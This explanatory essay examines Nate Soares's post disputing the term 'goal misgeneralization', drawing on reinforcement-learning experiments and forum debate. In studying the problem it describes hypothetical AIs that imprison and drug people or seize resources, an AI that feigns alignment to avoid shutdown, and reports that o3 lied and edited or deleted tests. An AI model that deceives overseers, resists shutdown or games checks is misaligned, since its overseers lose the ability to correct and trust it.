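# Nate Soares's "Misgeneralization as a misnomer" and the dispute over the term "goal misgeneralization"

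## What does "goal misgeneralization" mean, and where did the term come from?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system stays competent in situations unlike those it was trained in, but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback they gave it in training was correct. AI safety researchers adopted the term in 2022. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, objected to it in April 2023 in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that the word is misleading because the AI may never have had the intended goal. How far his objection applies depends on the term's original meaning, which was fairly specific.

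Most of the early examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a neural network, the agent, receives an observation (say, the pixels of a video game) and picks an action. The designers supply code that computes a reward during play, such as a positive number when the agent touches a coin and zero otherwise. After each batch of play, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable and actions that led to less become less probable. The reward shapes the network only through these adjustments, and nobody writes the goal itself into the network.

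The levels an agent plays in training are a sample of all the levels it could meet. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it meets later, and "generalization" is the field's ordinary word for how well a system does on inputs it has not seen before. Failures to generalize are common. For example, an image classifier that has learned from photographs of cows in Alpine pastures will typically miss a cow on a beach. The pasture was a proxy, which is something that goes along with the intended objective in training but can occur without it, or be absent when it is present, later.

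### The CoinRun experiment

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) wanted to show a system that keeps acting skilfully but does the wrong thing, which is a different kind of failure from a plain error such as misclassifying a cow. They published a revised version in 2022, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues, under the title *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best-known example of this failure comes from these two versions.

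The example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns the reward by reaching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right end. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 of these randomly generated levels, then tested it on new levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, and sometimes hit the coin by accident.

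During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" called for the same behavior, so the reward could not favor one over the other. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick out the coin under those conditions. They answer that real tasks are full of proxies like this one, and that the problem is hard precisely because the true objective can't be told apart from its proxies during training.

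The failure was easy to reduce, at least in this game. The team trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the training levels. At 2%, the agents ignored the coin about a third as often as before, according to an estimate by a reader who commented on the forum post that announced the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin moved around more. But the experimenters could vary the training this way because they knew which two things they had to separate, which a designer who has not thought of the proxy does not know.

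Other tests used different kinds of proxy. In one maze game, the reward was cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between color and shape. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

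The color test is an odd case of a wrong goal, because the training reward doesn't specify whether the intended goal was yellowness or line-shape. Inductive bias determines the outcome. This is the tendency of a given network and training method to arrive at one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. Whether the result counts as a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

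In a third game, collecting keys was a useful but imperfect proxy for the real goal of opening chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it came across them more often than it earned the actual reward.

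The revised paper also looked more closely at the CoinRun agent, which has two parts. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a given position, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to decide which of the actor's moves to reinforce. After training, the actor chooses moves without using the critic. Koch and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates, so its proxy for reward was the end wall. They then made the wall permeable. An actor with the same proxy would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but every time the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right (n = 114).

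One training run on one reward had therefore produced two different proxies, "be at the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor, and neither involved the coin. The researchers describe the actor's proxy as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They also draw an implication for safety, which is that even if the critic had learned the true value of every position, the actor might not act on it.

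### Two definitions

The paper's formal definition covers only reinforcement learning. Let S be the set of possible environment states and A the set of possible actions. A reward function R: S × A × S → ℝ assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, the action taken there and the next state. The agent trains on R, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now achieves low reward under R because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different objective, R′ ≠ R. The paper calls R the intended objective and R′ the behavioral objective. In CoinRun, R rewards touching the coin, and R′ would reward getting as far right as possible.

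The definition excludes two related failures. If the agent becomes incompetent in the new environment, the failure is capability misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that fails after they change the contrast of its input images. Goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to score badly on R, the measure used to train it. If the agent behaves badly but scores well on R, the designers chose the wrong R, and the failure is misspecification.

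The words "appears to optimize" are important. Koch and colleagues borrowed their notion of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". In their usage, a system has a behavioral objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps an observer predict what it will do. An agent that moves at random has no behavioral objective. They do not assume that the agent represents R′ internally, though it may.

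For the revised paper, they tried to turn this into a calculation that compares two explanations of the path an agent has followed. In the first, an "agent" has a goal from a list and mostly takes the best step towards it. In the second, a "device" has no goal and follows a fixed table that assigns a move to each situation. The method computes how probable the path is under each explanation, averaging over all the goals in the first case and all the tables in the second.

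The researchers tested the method on paths they had generated by rule in a small grid world. A path that led reliably to where the goal *used to be* was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. A path that imitated a memorized route and wandered at random elsewhere had only about a 7% chance of coming from an agent, according to the method. These results match the intuitive distinction between having a wrong goal and lacking skill. But the researchers acknowledge that a sensible list of goals is hard to write down and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For a game like CoinRun, people still have to judge by watching what the agent does.

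One of the paper's authors later called the definition "flawed in many ways" in a comment under *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. The commenter argued that an agent's inner goal might concern things that the states of the training environment do not include, in which case R and the goal are not the same type of object. The commenter also called it "sketchy" to ask what a reward function implies about situations outside the training distribution, but knew of no alternative without similarly serious flaws.

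A team at DeepMind led by Rohin Shah gave a broader definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). It applies to any learning system, with or without a reward, and like the other definition it requires no goal inside the system. A system goal-misgeneralizes if it performs well in training and then, in a new situation, competently pursues a goal that its designers did not want. The system must also have been able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, which excludes cases where it does something else merely because the intended task has become too hard.

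The clearest illustration in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) is an agent that moves around a simulated 3D landscape and has to visit several colored spheres in the right order. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an "expert" bot always visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns that following the bot earns reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and kept losing reward.

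The agent did far worse than one that moves at random, according to the notes to the videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*. It also observes its reward, so at every step it had evidence that it was going wrong. The added condition matters here because the agent kept following even though it had the evidence it needed to stop and could move around perfectly well.

The team did not want to confine the definition to reinforcement learning, and an example with a language model shows why. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model of the time, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one unknown or three. When there were none, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The examples were equally consistent with "ask for whatever you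 need to know" and "always ask at least one question".

These experiments gave the term its meaning, but they are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. They date from 2021 and 2022 and mostly involve small networks in simple games. Koch's team built test environments to produce the failure, and many of the DeepMind examples also came from people trying to demonstrate it, a limitation that *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges. The anti-expert case is slightly stronger evidence because it came from earlier work on how agents learn from one another, and Shah and colleagues had not designed it to go wrong.

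### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

The distinction is older than the term. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues described a "reward-result gap" between what designers train a model to optimize and what it appears to be optimizing. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) distinguished systems whose capabilities fail to carry over to a new situation from systems whose capabilities carry over but whose objective does not. He proposed treating robustness as having two axes, roughly capability and alignment, instead of one. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because a hopelessly confused system may do less damage than one that competently pursues the wrong objective. In 2020, Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Mikulik on an influential 2019 report about learned optimization, coined "objective robustness" for the second axis.

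Koch and colleagues inherited this vocabulary. Their 2021 paper uses "objective robustness failures" throughout, as does Shah's comment on the announcement by jbkjr and Langosco that June. Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the revised paper adopted the term from his team's manuscript, which it cites as forthcoming. The revised paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in the summer of 2022, and the DeepMind paper followed in October.

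According to the revised paper, the researchers switched terms to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two names for one phenomenon. They also decided against the older term "mesa-optimization", which refers to a trained model that itself runs a search for good outcomes. A footnote explains that they preferred a name that stressed the connection to research on generalization under distribution shift and did not depend on any notion of optimization. In that research, a model "generalizes" in some way whenever it produces outputs on new inputs, regardless of how it works internally.

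## What did Soares object to?

Langosco and colleagues intended the term "goal misgeneralization" to be neutral about how an AI works inside, but Nate Soares thought it still suggested something about that. Most of his post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, published on April 6, 2023, is about two different failures that he thought people were lumping together under the term. He objects to the term itself in two paragraphs, both in parentheses.

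### Two AIs that seem to make people happy

Soares describes two AIs that behave the same way during training. They tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen when someone needs to talk. Once they are more capable and have been deployed, both turn out badly, but for different reasons.

One of them, which can be called the wrong-concept AI, cares about something like "making people happy". But its concept of happiness matches the designers' only in ordinary cases. Once the AI is powerful enough, it puts every human in a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates.

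The other, the mixed-goals AI, was never trying to make people happy. It had various other goals, such as basic desires for energy and memory, which in training happened to balance out in a way that led it to make people happy. When the AI becomes more capable, that balance is upset, and it uses most of the universe for things that have little to do with happiness.

Soares thinks the remedies are "pretty different". With the wrong-concept AI, the designers have to make its concept match the one they hoped to transmit, even in extreme cases. With the mixed-goals AI, they have to get it to care about one particular concept, instead of a "complicated mess" that happens to match the target in training.

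The extreme cases matter because of what Soares wants an AI to do. Happiness is only his example of a goal, not one he recommends. In the long run he would aim for something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. In the short run he would aim for a "pivotal act", a limited task that ends the period of acute danger from AI and buys time to reflect. An AI that can do this must be able to do things that humans can't, so it will also be able to bring about extreme situations that humans can't.

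He adds that his list of failures is incomplete and that the failures can overlap. An AI might care about something else entirely and act as if it wanted people to be happy only because it knows its operators would otherwise shut it down. Another might change its goals substantially as it reflects on them and modifies itself. A single AI could also fail in both of the original ways, by spending most of its resources on memory and energy for unrelated tasks and a small fraction on drugged, vaguely human creatures.

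### A worked example

The table illustrates the difference with made-up numbers that do not come from Soares. Each AI takes the available action with the highest score in its column.

| Action | Happiness, as the designers mean it | Wrong-concept AI | Mixed-goals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Idle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give everyone opiates | −10 | 50 | 1 |
| Build power plants and computers | 0 | 0 | 50 |

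In training, the AIs can only tell jokes or idle. Both tell jokes, as the designers want, because jokes score 3 and idling scores 1. If the designers' column is the reward, both AIs earn 3 every time, and neither their behavior nor their rewards distinguish them from each other or from an AI that shares the designers' idea of happiness.

In deployment, all four actions are available, but each AI's scores are the same as in training. The designers would still choose jokes. The wrong-concept AI now chooses opiates, which score 50 in its column and −10 in the designers'. The mixed-goals AI builds power plants and computers, which score 50 in its column and 0 in the designers'.

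The 3 for jokes in the last column may have nothing to do with people's feelings. Perhaps the operators give more electricity and memory to an AI that cheers people up, and the AI values the electricity at 2 and the memory at 1. Jokes are then the best way to get both until the AI can build its own power plants.

The table also shows why one remedy may not work for both AIs. Suppose the designers add opiates to the training options, with a reward of −10. The wrong-concept AI would choose them and be penalized, so training would start to correct it. The mixed-goals AI would pass this test unchanged, because it already prefers jokes (3) to opiates (1). If the designers add power plants and computers instead, the mixed-goals AI fails and the wrong-concept AI goes on telling jokes. Designers can only add actions that they have thought of and can safely let an AI try, and the extreme cases that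 worry Soares may meet neither condition.

The reward was right for every action in this example, and both AIs pursue their goals competently, so both would count as goal misgeneralization as Shah's team defined it. If the designers had mistakenly given opiates a high reward, the wrong-concept AI would be a case of misspecification instead. Soares doesn't say what reward he has in mind.

### Why he finds the word misleading

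Soares calls "misgeneralization" misleading for both AIs but "an even worse fit" for the one with mixed goals. He gives an example from evolution. Inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, an animal's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring or those of its relatives. Natural selection favored primates that had more of it, much as a training algorithm favors behavior that earns more reward. The primates ate and mated in ways that served their fitness, but these behaviors served it less well once some primates became clever enough to invent condoms and junk food.

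Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is the wrong word for this because genetic fitness was never the primates' internally represented goal. They hardly had the concept, and they weren't mentally optimizing for whatever "shreds" of it they had. The word would fit if they had been trying to satisfy a concept of fitness and had stretched it in some strange way to cover new cases. For example, a creature might want descendants and somehow persuade itself that sex with a condom will produce them.

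The mixed-goals AI is like the primates, except that it pursues energy and memory instead of food and sex. It didn't start with a goal of making people happy and then extend that goal badly.

The case against the word "misgeneralization" is weaker for the wrong-concept AI, and Soares doesn't argue it separately. This AI has a concept of happiness and applies it to new situations, which sounds a lot like generalizing. Soares would presumably reply that the concept was never the designers' concept. In the table, this AI values opiates at 50 from the beginning, so when it hands them out, it is acting on the goal it already had and isn't making a mistake in extending that goal.

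One clear case is enough to show that a process can select for something without producing a mind that aims at it, and the primates are such a case. The example does not show how often AI training will turn out this way, and people disagree about whether evolution is a good guide to AI training.

### The "skill issue" reply

Soares's practical worry is that people who conflate these failures will more easily dismiss all of them. He writes that he has "many times" met people who regard the wrong-concept AI as a "skill issue". They think the AI drugs everyone because it isn't smart enough to know what "make people happy" means, and that a smarter AI would. Language models make this view more tempting, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released about three weeks before the post, could already explain why pumping isolated people full of opioids shouldn't count as making them happy.

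Soares accepts most of this. He agrees that an AI capable enough to transform the world will probably be able to work out what humans mean by happiness. But he thinks "the issue is, as always, making the AI care." In the table, the wrong-concept AI could know every number in the designers' column, including the −10, and still choose by the numbers in its own column.

Soares sketches how this might happen. Designers reward an AI when it makes people happy, and separately train something to observe the world and work out what humans mean by "happiness". The resulting system could contain both an accurate concept of happiness and a trained-in target that differs wildly from it in extreme cases. The two are not connected just because the designers used the word "happy" for both.

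In a footnote, Soares says that something like coherent extrapolated volition is harder for an AI to represent at all, because people have written much less about what an ideal future would be like than about happy people. So for the goal he would eventually want an AI to have, a lack of understanding could be part of the problem too.

The "skill issue" reply has even less force against the mixed-goals AI, which isn't pursuing any version of happiness that a better understanding could correct. Soares notes that his answer sets this case aside, although he doubts that an AI would by default end up with one clean concept, even a wrong one. He expects something more like "a thousand shards of desire". His distinction matters in practice because someone who thinks only of the wrong-concept AI, and believes greater intelligence will fix it, may never consider the failure that Soares thinks more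 likely.

Soares bases his claim that people make this mistake on his own conversations with them. The post has no survey and few examples, though it names one paper that he thinks mixes the two failures together.

### Do Ngo, Chan and Mindermann mix the two failures?

In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that realistic training methods could plausibly give very capable AI systems goals that humans would find highly undesirable. He wrote the first version alone, and Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined him for later ones. The version current when Soares posted is dated February 22, 2023.

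That version defines goal misgeneralization by competent but undesirable behavior, much as Langosco's and Shah's teams did. Both of Soares's AIs fit this description, so he is right that the term covers both. Any definition based only on behavior will group together failures with different internal causes.

However, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann go on to discuss goals that a system represents internally, and they give three reasons why training might reinforce misaligned ones:

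- The rewards may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. If supervisors hold false beliefs, for example, a system may earn more by being convincing than by telling the truth, and learn to aim for that.
- The system may become fixated on the feedback mechanism, and aim for something like the highest possible number in the supervisor's records. This could happen even if the designers had specified the rewards correctly.
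- Some feature of the training tasks may go along with reward without being what the designers wanted. Many real tasks involve acquiring resources, so training might consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them.

This list sorts misaligned goals by what caused training to reinforce them, while Soares sorts them by what the AI ends up with, either a single wrong concept or a balance of several goals. The two sets of categories don't match one to one. A system that aims to be convincing is a little like the wrong-concept AI, because it pursues a near miss of what its designers wanted, but a misleading feature of the training tasks could also produce a single wrong concept. A system that values resources for their own sake is much like the mixed-goals AI, which desires energy and memory.

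Ngo and his co-authors also allow for a system that learns several goals at once, some aligned and some not, and they expect that these might interact in complex ways in new situations, as competing drives do in people. Soares's criticism of their label is fair, and so is his criticism that they don't clearly separate his two cases, but it would be unfair to read him as saying that they had noticed only one of them.

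Soares's objection applies more strongly to the original version of August 2022, in which Ngo uses "goal misgeneralization" as another name for inner misalignment, the broad problem of a system failing to learn the desired goals internally. Almost any unwanted goal could then count as goal misgeneralization if the rewards were correct. But Ngo also warns there that a system's goals are "a different concept" from the reward function used to train it, and predicts that systems will learn a mix of desirable and undesirable goals. He and Soares were therefore fairly close on the substance.

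The overlap remains in a later version, which cites work from after Soares's post but still lists the three reasons and allows for several goals. That version also gives an example in which both of Soares's failures occur together. A system has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. Because it can search through a wide range of ways to make money, it will probably find some that are honest by its standard but dishonest by ours, and its goal of making money gives it a reason to use them.

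The same version answers the "skill issue" reply much as Soares does. A highly capable model might well understand what its developers wanted, but a simple optimization algorithm, not the model, selects its goals. The algorithm favors goals that do well in training or are simple to represent, whether or not they are desirable.

### The sharp left turn

Both of Soares's AIs go wrong once they become more capable, but he says little in the post about why an AI's capabilities would grow without its goals improving too. He had given his reasons the year before in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's capabilities begin to generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* doesn't include the term, though both posts use the example of primates and condoms.

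In the earlier post, Soares imagines an AI that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. It probably wouldn't have been trained specifically for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and he doesn't assume that the AI would have to improve its own design.

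Soares explains the gap by saying that an AI learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks. Those lessons have a simple logical structure behind them, as arithmetic lies behind every problem about counting apples. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", which a system tends to slide into if its designers push it far enough. But he calls the AI's goal a "free parameter", because good reasoning serves almost any goal, so becoming better at it doesn't draw the AI towards the one its designers prefer.

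Better reasoning may also undo what the designers achieved earlier. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations to follow objectives given in English, to let its operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI works out that it can't achieve much if it is shut down, whatever its goals, and the training to accept shutdown fails. Its correct answers to moral dilemmas didn't prevent this because they showed what it understood but not what it was pursuing, a point Soares later made in reply to the "skill issue" argument.

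In the table above, a sharp left turn would be a sudden move from two available actions to four. But the later post's argument doesn't depend on the move being sudden. An AI with the mixed goals in the last column never had the designers' goal, whether power plants become available overnight or over ten years, so someone could reject the idea of a sharp left turn and still agree with Soares about the word "misgeneralization".

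The prediction is harder to assess than the complaint about terminology. Soares bases much of it on the single case of human evolution, and he grants that human designers have a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee problems and adjust the training. He mentions several objections, such as that human culture explains our advantage over other animals, but declines to argue them at length. He also admits that, inconveniently, most of the early evidence he would expect had already appeared, so people who were still skeptical would probably remain so until it was too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. An AI that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might also change it, but he could not specify those thresholds in advance and hoped only to recognize them when he saw them.

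## Does the word imply that the AI once had the intended goal?

Soares takes "misgeneralization" to mean a mistake an AI makes in extending a concept it already has. Several commenters on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* read the word differently, and one commenter proposed a replacement. Others focused more on his two AIs, questioning whether their failures were really different or whether both counted as goal misgeneralization.

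### Whose mistake is it?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who had sometimes used the term himself, thought that he and Soares understood both parts of the word "misgeneralization" differently. On his reading of the post, Soares takes generalizing to be a mental move by the agent. Byrnes meant it as a neutral description of something that always happens. An agent is updated by rewards in some situations and then acts in others, and whatever it does there is, by definition, how it generalized. In this sense, the primates who invented condoms generalized from the environment that had shaped them, without needing a concept of genetic fitness.

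The prefix "mis" doesn't specify which standard the agent fails to meet. Byrnes took Soares to mean that the agent goes wrong by its own standard, or perhaps by some objective standard of correct generalization. Byrnes meant that it goes wrong from the programmer's point of view. A programmer who expects her software to do X, and sees it do Y, will say that it did the wrong thing. She is comparing its behavior with her own plan, without claiming that the software ever had that plan. Byrnes granted that people could fall into the confusion Soares describes, but he had not checked whether anyone had.

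A commenter whom Byrnes calls Joe agreed with this analysis but still found the word unhelpful, because it suggests "too strong an idea of some natural correct generalization". He pointed out that children "misbehave" by their parents' standards, whereas a gun "misfires" when it fails to do what guns are for. Joe accepted that "misgeneralize" could work like "misbehave", but doubted that using it this way helps people think or communicate clearly. He suggested "malgeneralization" instead, for a result that is unwelcome but not incorrect. Byrnes was not immediately convinced that this was better, and Joe's own reservation was that people might take it as short for "malicious generalization".

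Another commenter tried to define a natural correct generalization for the word to refer to. On this definition, training with unlimited data and time should converge on an ideal implementation of the objective, and misgeneralization is whatever goes wrong before that limit. But the same commenter noted that most training objectives make no sense outside the kind of data they are defined on. For example, "Predict the next word of this human-written text" specifies nothing where no human has written anything.

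In the CoinRun experiment, a billion more training levels with the coin at the right-hand end would still have rewarded an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right equally. Only levels with the coin somewhere else can distinguish the two, and the designers would add such levels because they want an agent that seeks coins. If they had wanted an agent that runs right, they would have complained about one that turned back for a misplaced coin.

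Joe is therefore right that the training data alone don't determine which extension is correct. But the designers' intention can still serve as the standard, as it does for ordinary software, so the term is at least coherent. There is little evidence on whether it misleads readers. One other commenter thought the term described the general problem fairly, but agreed with Soares that "generalize" can suggest intentional extrapolation. A few forum comments can show that both readings occur, but not how common either one is.

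### Misgeneralizing without a goal inside

Another commenter defended the term by saying that the system's "behavioral goal" misgeneralizes, not any goal inside it. This is the behavioral objective in Langosco's definition. *Goal Misgeneralization*, which came out six months before Soares's post, did not require an internal goal either. The commenter added that people speak this way partly to avoid thorny questions about a system's innate goals, because people in machine learning are averse to philosophy.

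In the commenter's account of CoinRun, an observer of the training levels could describe the agent as pursuing the coin, the right-hand end of the level or as much reward as possible. When the researchers move the coin, "pursues the coin" no longer fits the agent's behavior. The commenter compares this to an image classifier that seems to detect huskies until it is tested on a husky that isn't standing in snow.

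On this reading, the AI had the intended goal only in the sense that its behavior in training was consistent with that goal, as it was with several others. Nothing inside the agent has to change when the coin moves for the observer to learn which descriptions still fit its behavior. One could even say that the observer misgeneralized, by expecting "pursues the coin" to keep predicting the agent's behavior.

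This is a good answer to the claim that the term is a misnomer, and Soares doesn't discuss the definitions that support the answer. But it has a drawback for anyone who cares about what happens inside the AI.

Soares's two AIs behave identically in training, so an observer can ascribe the same goals to both, and also to a third AI that cheers people up only to avoid being shut down. The observer can't tell the three apart until they behave differently, which is too late if the AI is by then strong enough to lock everyone in a cell. To know in advance which of the three they have, designers need evidence of a difference that already exists in training. Since the behavior is the same, that difference has to be internal.

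One commenter agreed with Soares on this point, despite finding much of his general outlook unpersuasive. Systems that behave alike in training can diverge for different reasons, and the commenter wanted to distinguish them. In particular, the commenter wanted to separate goal misgeneralization from "deceptive alignment", in which an AI behaves well in training to avoid correction.

The drawback is tolerable, because researchers who define a failure by behavior can still investigate its causes, as Langosco's team did when they compared the CoinRun agent's actor with its critic. Their term names a symptom, as "fever" does, and a doctor who uses that word can still look for the infection. The danger is that someone will mistake the symptom's name for a diagnosis, which is roughly what Soares thought was happening.

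### Are the two failures really different?

One commenter could not see the distinction and argued that the wrong-concept AI is a special case of the mixed-goals AI, with only one goal in the mixture. If opiates are the best way to satisfy its concept of happiness, then something other than happiness was producing its good behavior all along. Another commenter similarly said that both AIs were pursuing "shmappiness", an invented word, though different varieties of it. On this view, the remedy is also the same for both AIs, because the designers have to get the right goal into each.

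The first of these commenters also doubted that anyone can say what counts as one goal, because the answer depends on the concepts used to describe it. In the previous section's example, the mixed-goals AI values electricity at 2 and memory at 1, which looks like two goals, but someone who thinks in terms of "computing resources" could say that it has a single, clean goal.

This is a strong objection to counting goals, and Soares invites it when he contrasts "one clean alt-happy concept" with "a thousand shards of desire". But the distinction doesn't depend entirely on counting, since penalizing opiates in the worked example helps with only one of the two AIs. The wrong-concept AI's idea of happiness is close enough to the designers' that they can look for the unusual cases where it fails. A desire for electricity has no such connection with happiness. It will stop producing cheerful behavior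 wherever the AI finds a better source of power, and a designer thinking about happiness has no particular reason to look there.

The difference is still a matter of degree, as the commenter suspected, and Soares himself says one AI could fail in both ways. The difference matters mainly because it affects which situations the designers should test.

The same commenter questioned Soares's worry that conflating the failures leads people to dismiss them as a "skill issue". The commenter replied that people who say this are missing the difference between knowing something and caring about it. Someone could distinguish Soares's two AIs perfectly and still miss that difference.

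As an experiment, someone in the comment thread posted a summary of Soares's post written by GPT-4. The summary lists the two failures separately, but it attributes the wrong-concept AI's behavior to "wrong understanding of edge-cases", which is close to the view Soares was trying to correct. Later, it does include his point that understanding is not enough. This is only one example, but it supports the commenter's suspicion that separating the two failures does not by itself prevent the mistake.

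### What would the reward have been for opiates?

One of the Langosco paper's authors objected on more technical grounds that the wrong-concept AI is not a case of goal misgeneralization. Under the paper's definition, the agent has to do badly on the objective that trained it. If designers reward an agent for making humans happy, and it later does so by confining them and giving them heroin, it "is doing fine on the training objective". The author therefore called the wrong-concept AI a case of misspecification and only the mixed-goals AI a case of misgeneralization. The author otherwise agreed with much of the post, including that the two problems need different solutions.

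Richard Ngo had made the same distinction in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). When a trained system behaves competently but badly in a new environment, Ngo asks how the original reward function would score the behavior. He calls the failure reward misspecification, or outer misalignment, if the score would be high, and goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, if it would be low.

Applying this test to Soares's AIs requires knowing how the reward function scores the use of opiates, which neither AI could use in training. Suppose two companies each train an AI on the happiness example. One has its designers judge the result of each action, and the other uses a program that counts smiles. The numbers are again made up.

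| Action | Reward if designers judge the result | Reward if a program counts smiles | Available in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Idle | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Give everyone opiates | −10 | 50 | No |
| Build power plants and computers | 0 | 0 | No |

Suppose that both companies end up with the wrong-concept AI, which hands out opiates as soon as it can. By Ngo's test, this is goal misgeneralization at the company whose designers judge the results, because the behavior would score −10 there, but misspecification at the company that counts smiles, where it would score 50. The mixed-goals AI counts as goal misgeneralization at either company, because it builds power plants, which score 0 under both systems.

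Yet the two companies' training runs could have been identical. Both paid 3 for jokes and 1 for idling, and neither paid anything for opiates, because the AI never gave anyone any. If the runs also started from the same network and used the same random numbers, they would have produced exactly the same AI. A reward that the AI never received cannot have adjusted the network, so the −10 and the 50 can't explain why it wants to drug people. (An AI that had read the reward program and cared about its output would be an exception, since it could work out the 50 for itself.)

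There may not even be an entry for opiates. A program returns some number for any input it can process, but many systems learn from people's ratings, and nobody has rated outcomes that never occurred. It is also unclear whose ratings would count. A world of drugged prisoners might horrify the designers, but the prisoners might give it the highest rating. One commenter started to sort Soares's cases using categories from the 2019 report on learned optimization, and found that the answer seemed to depend on whether the people in the cells really were happy.

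Other commenters tried the same exercise and disagreed. One called the wrong-concept AI an outer failure and the mixed-goals AI an inner one. Another replied that both were outer failures, and compared the mixed-goals AI to the Allies of the Second World War, whose separate aims gave them a common goal until they defeated the Nazis. Someone then objected that the mixed-goals AI was an inner failure, like an agent that learns to run to one corner of a maze because the apple was always there. Earlier in 2023, Rohin Shah had published a post on this kind of difficulty, *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused*.

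One way to avoid the problem is to consider only the feedback that the system actually received. All of it was correct at both companies, so the wrong-concept AI would count as a case of goal misgeneralization at both. This fits Shah's team's broader definition, which is about good performance in training and an undesired goal afterwards. The same AI can therefore be a case of goal misgeneralization under one research team's definition but not under the other's.

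The missing entry does matter for what the designers should do next. If they let the AI try opiates in a safe simulation and continue training, the company whose designers judge the results will penalize the behavior, and the company that counts smiles will reinforce it. So the Langosco paper's author was pointing to a real difference between reward systems, but the difference is in what further training would do. It is little evidence of how the AI came to have its goal or whether it ever had the intended one.

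### The word since 2023

Byrnes later moved towards Joe's position. In April 2025 he wrote in *steve2152's Shortform*, his thread of brief notes, that a few people were trying to get "goal malgeneralization" to catch on. He thought it seemed like an improvement and said he might start using it. According to Byrnes, Soares dislikes "misgeneralization" because it suggests that the AI is making a mistake "by its own lights". This is slightly narrower than Soares's original complaint, which was that the primates had hardly any concept of genetic fitness to make a mistake about.

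The same note shows that the term can refer to more than behavior. Byrnes works on a type of AI that uses a learned value function to judge its plans. He had been using "inner alignment" to mean that this function's estimates agree with the reward the plans eventually earn, and he realized that a failure of this kind of alignment was more or less what others called goal misgeneralization. The fault is then in a component of the AI that helps choose its actions. Byrnes acknowledged that his usage did not perfectly match other people's.

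Soon afterwards he ran into the problem of unknown rewards with a real system. Users of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, reported that it lied and cheated, for example by editing the tests meant to check its code. Many people called this "reward hacking", which Byrnes defines as getting a high reward in training through strategies the designers did not want. He objected that o3 receives no reward when a customer uses it. It may have earned rewards by cheating during training, or its training may have been cheat-proof but made it ruthless about getting results, and this "(mis)generalized" into cheating later. He could not tell which, because the behavior looks the same from outside and the answer depends on what OpenAI had rewarded.

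Others in the discussion preferred a broader usage, pointing out that AI companies speak of reward hacking when a model games a test outside training. Byrnes replied with the example of a customer who asks o3 to debug some code without cheating and finds that it has deleted the tests. Because the model has not done what the customer specified, Byrnes saw no sense in which it was gaming a specification.

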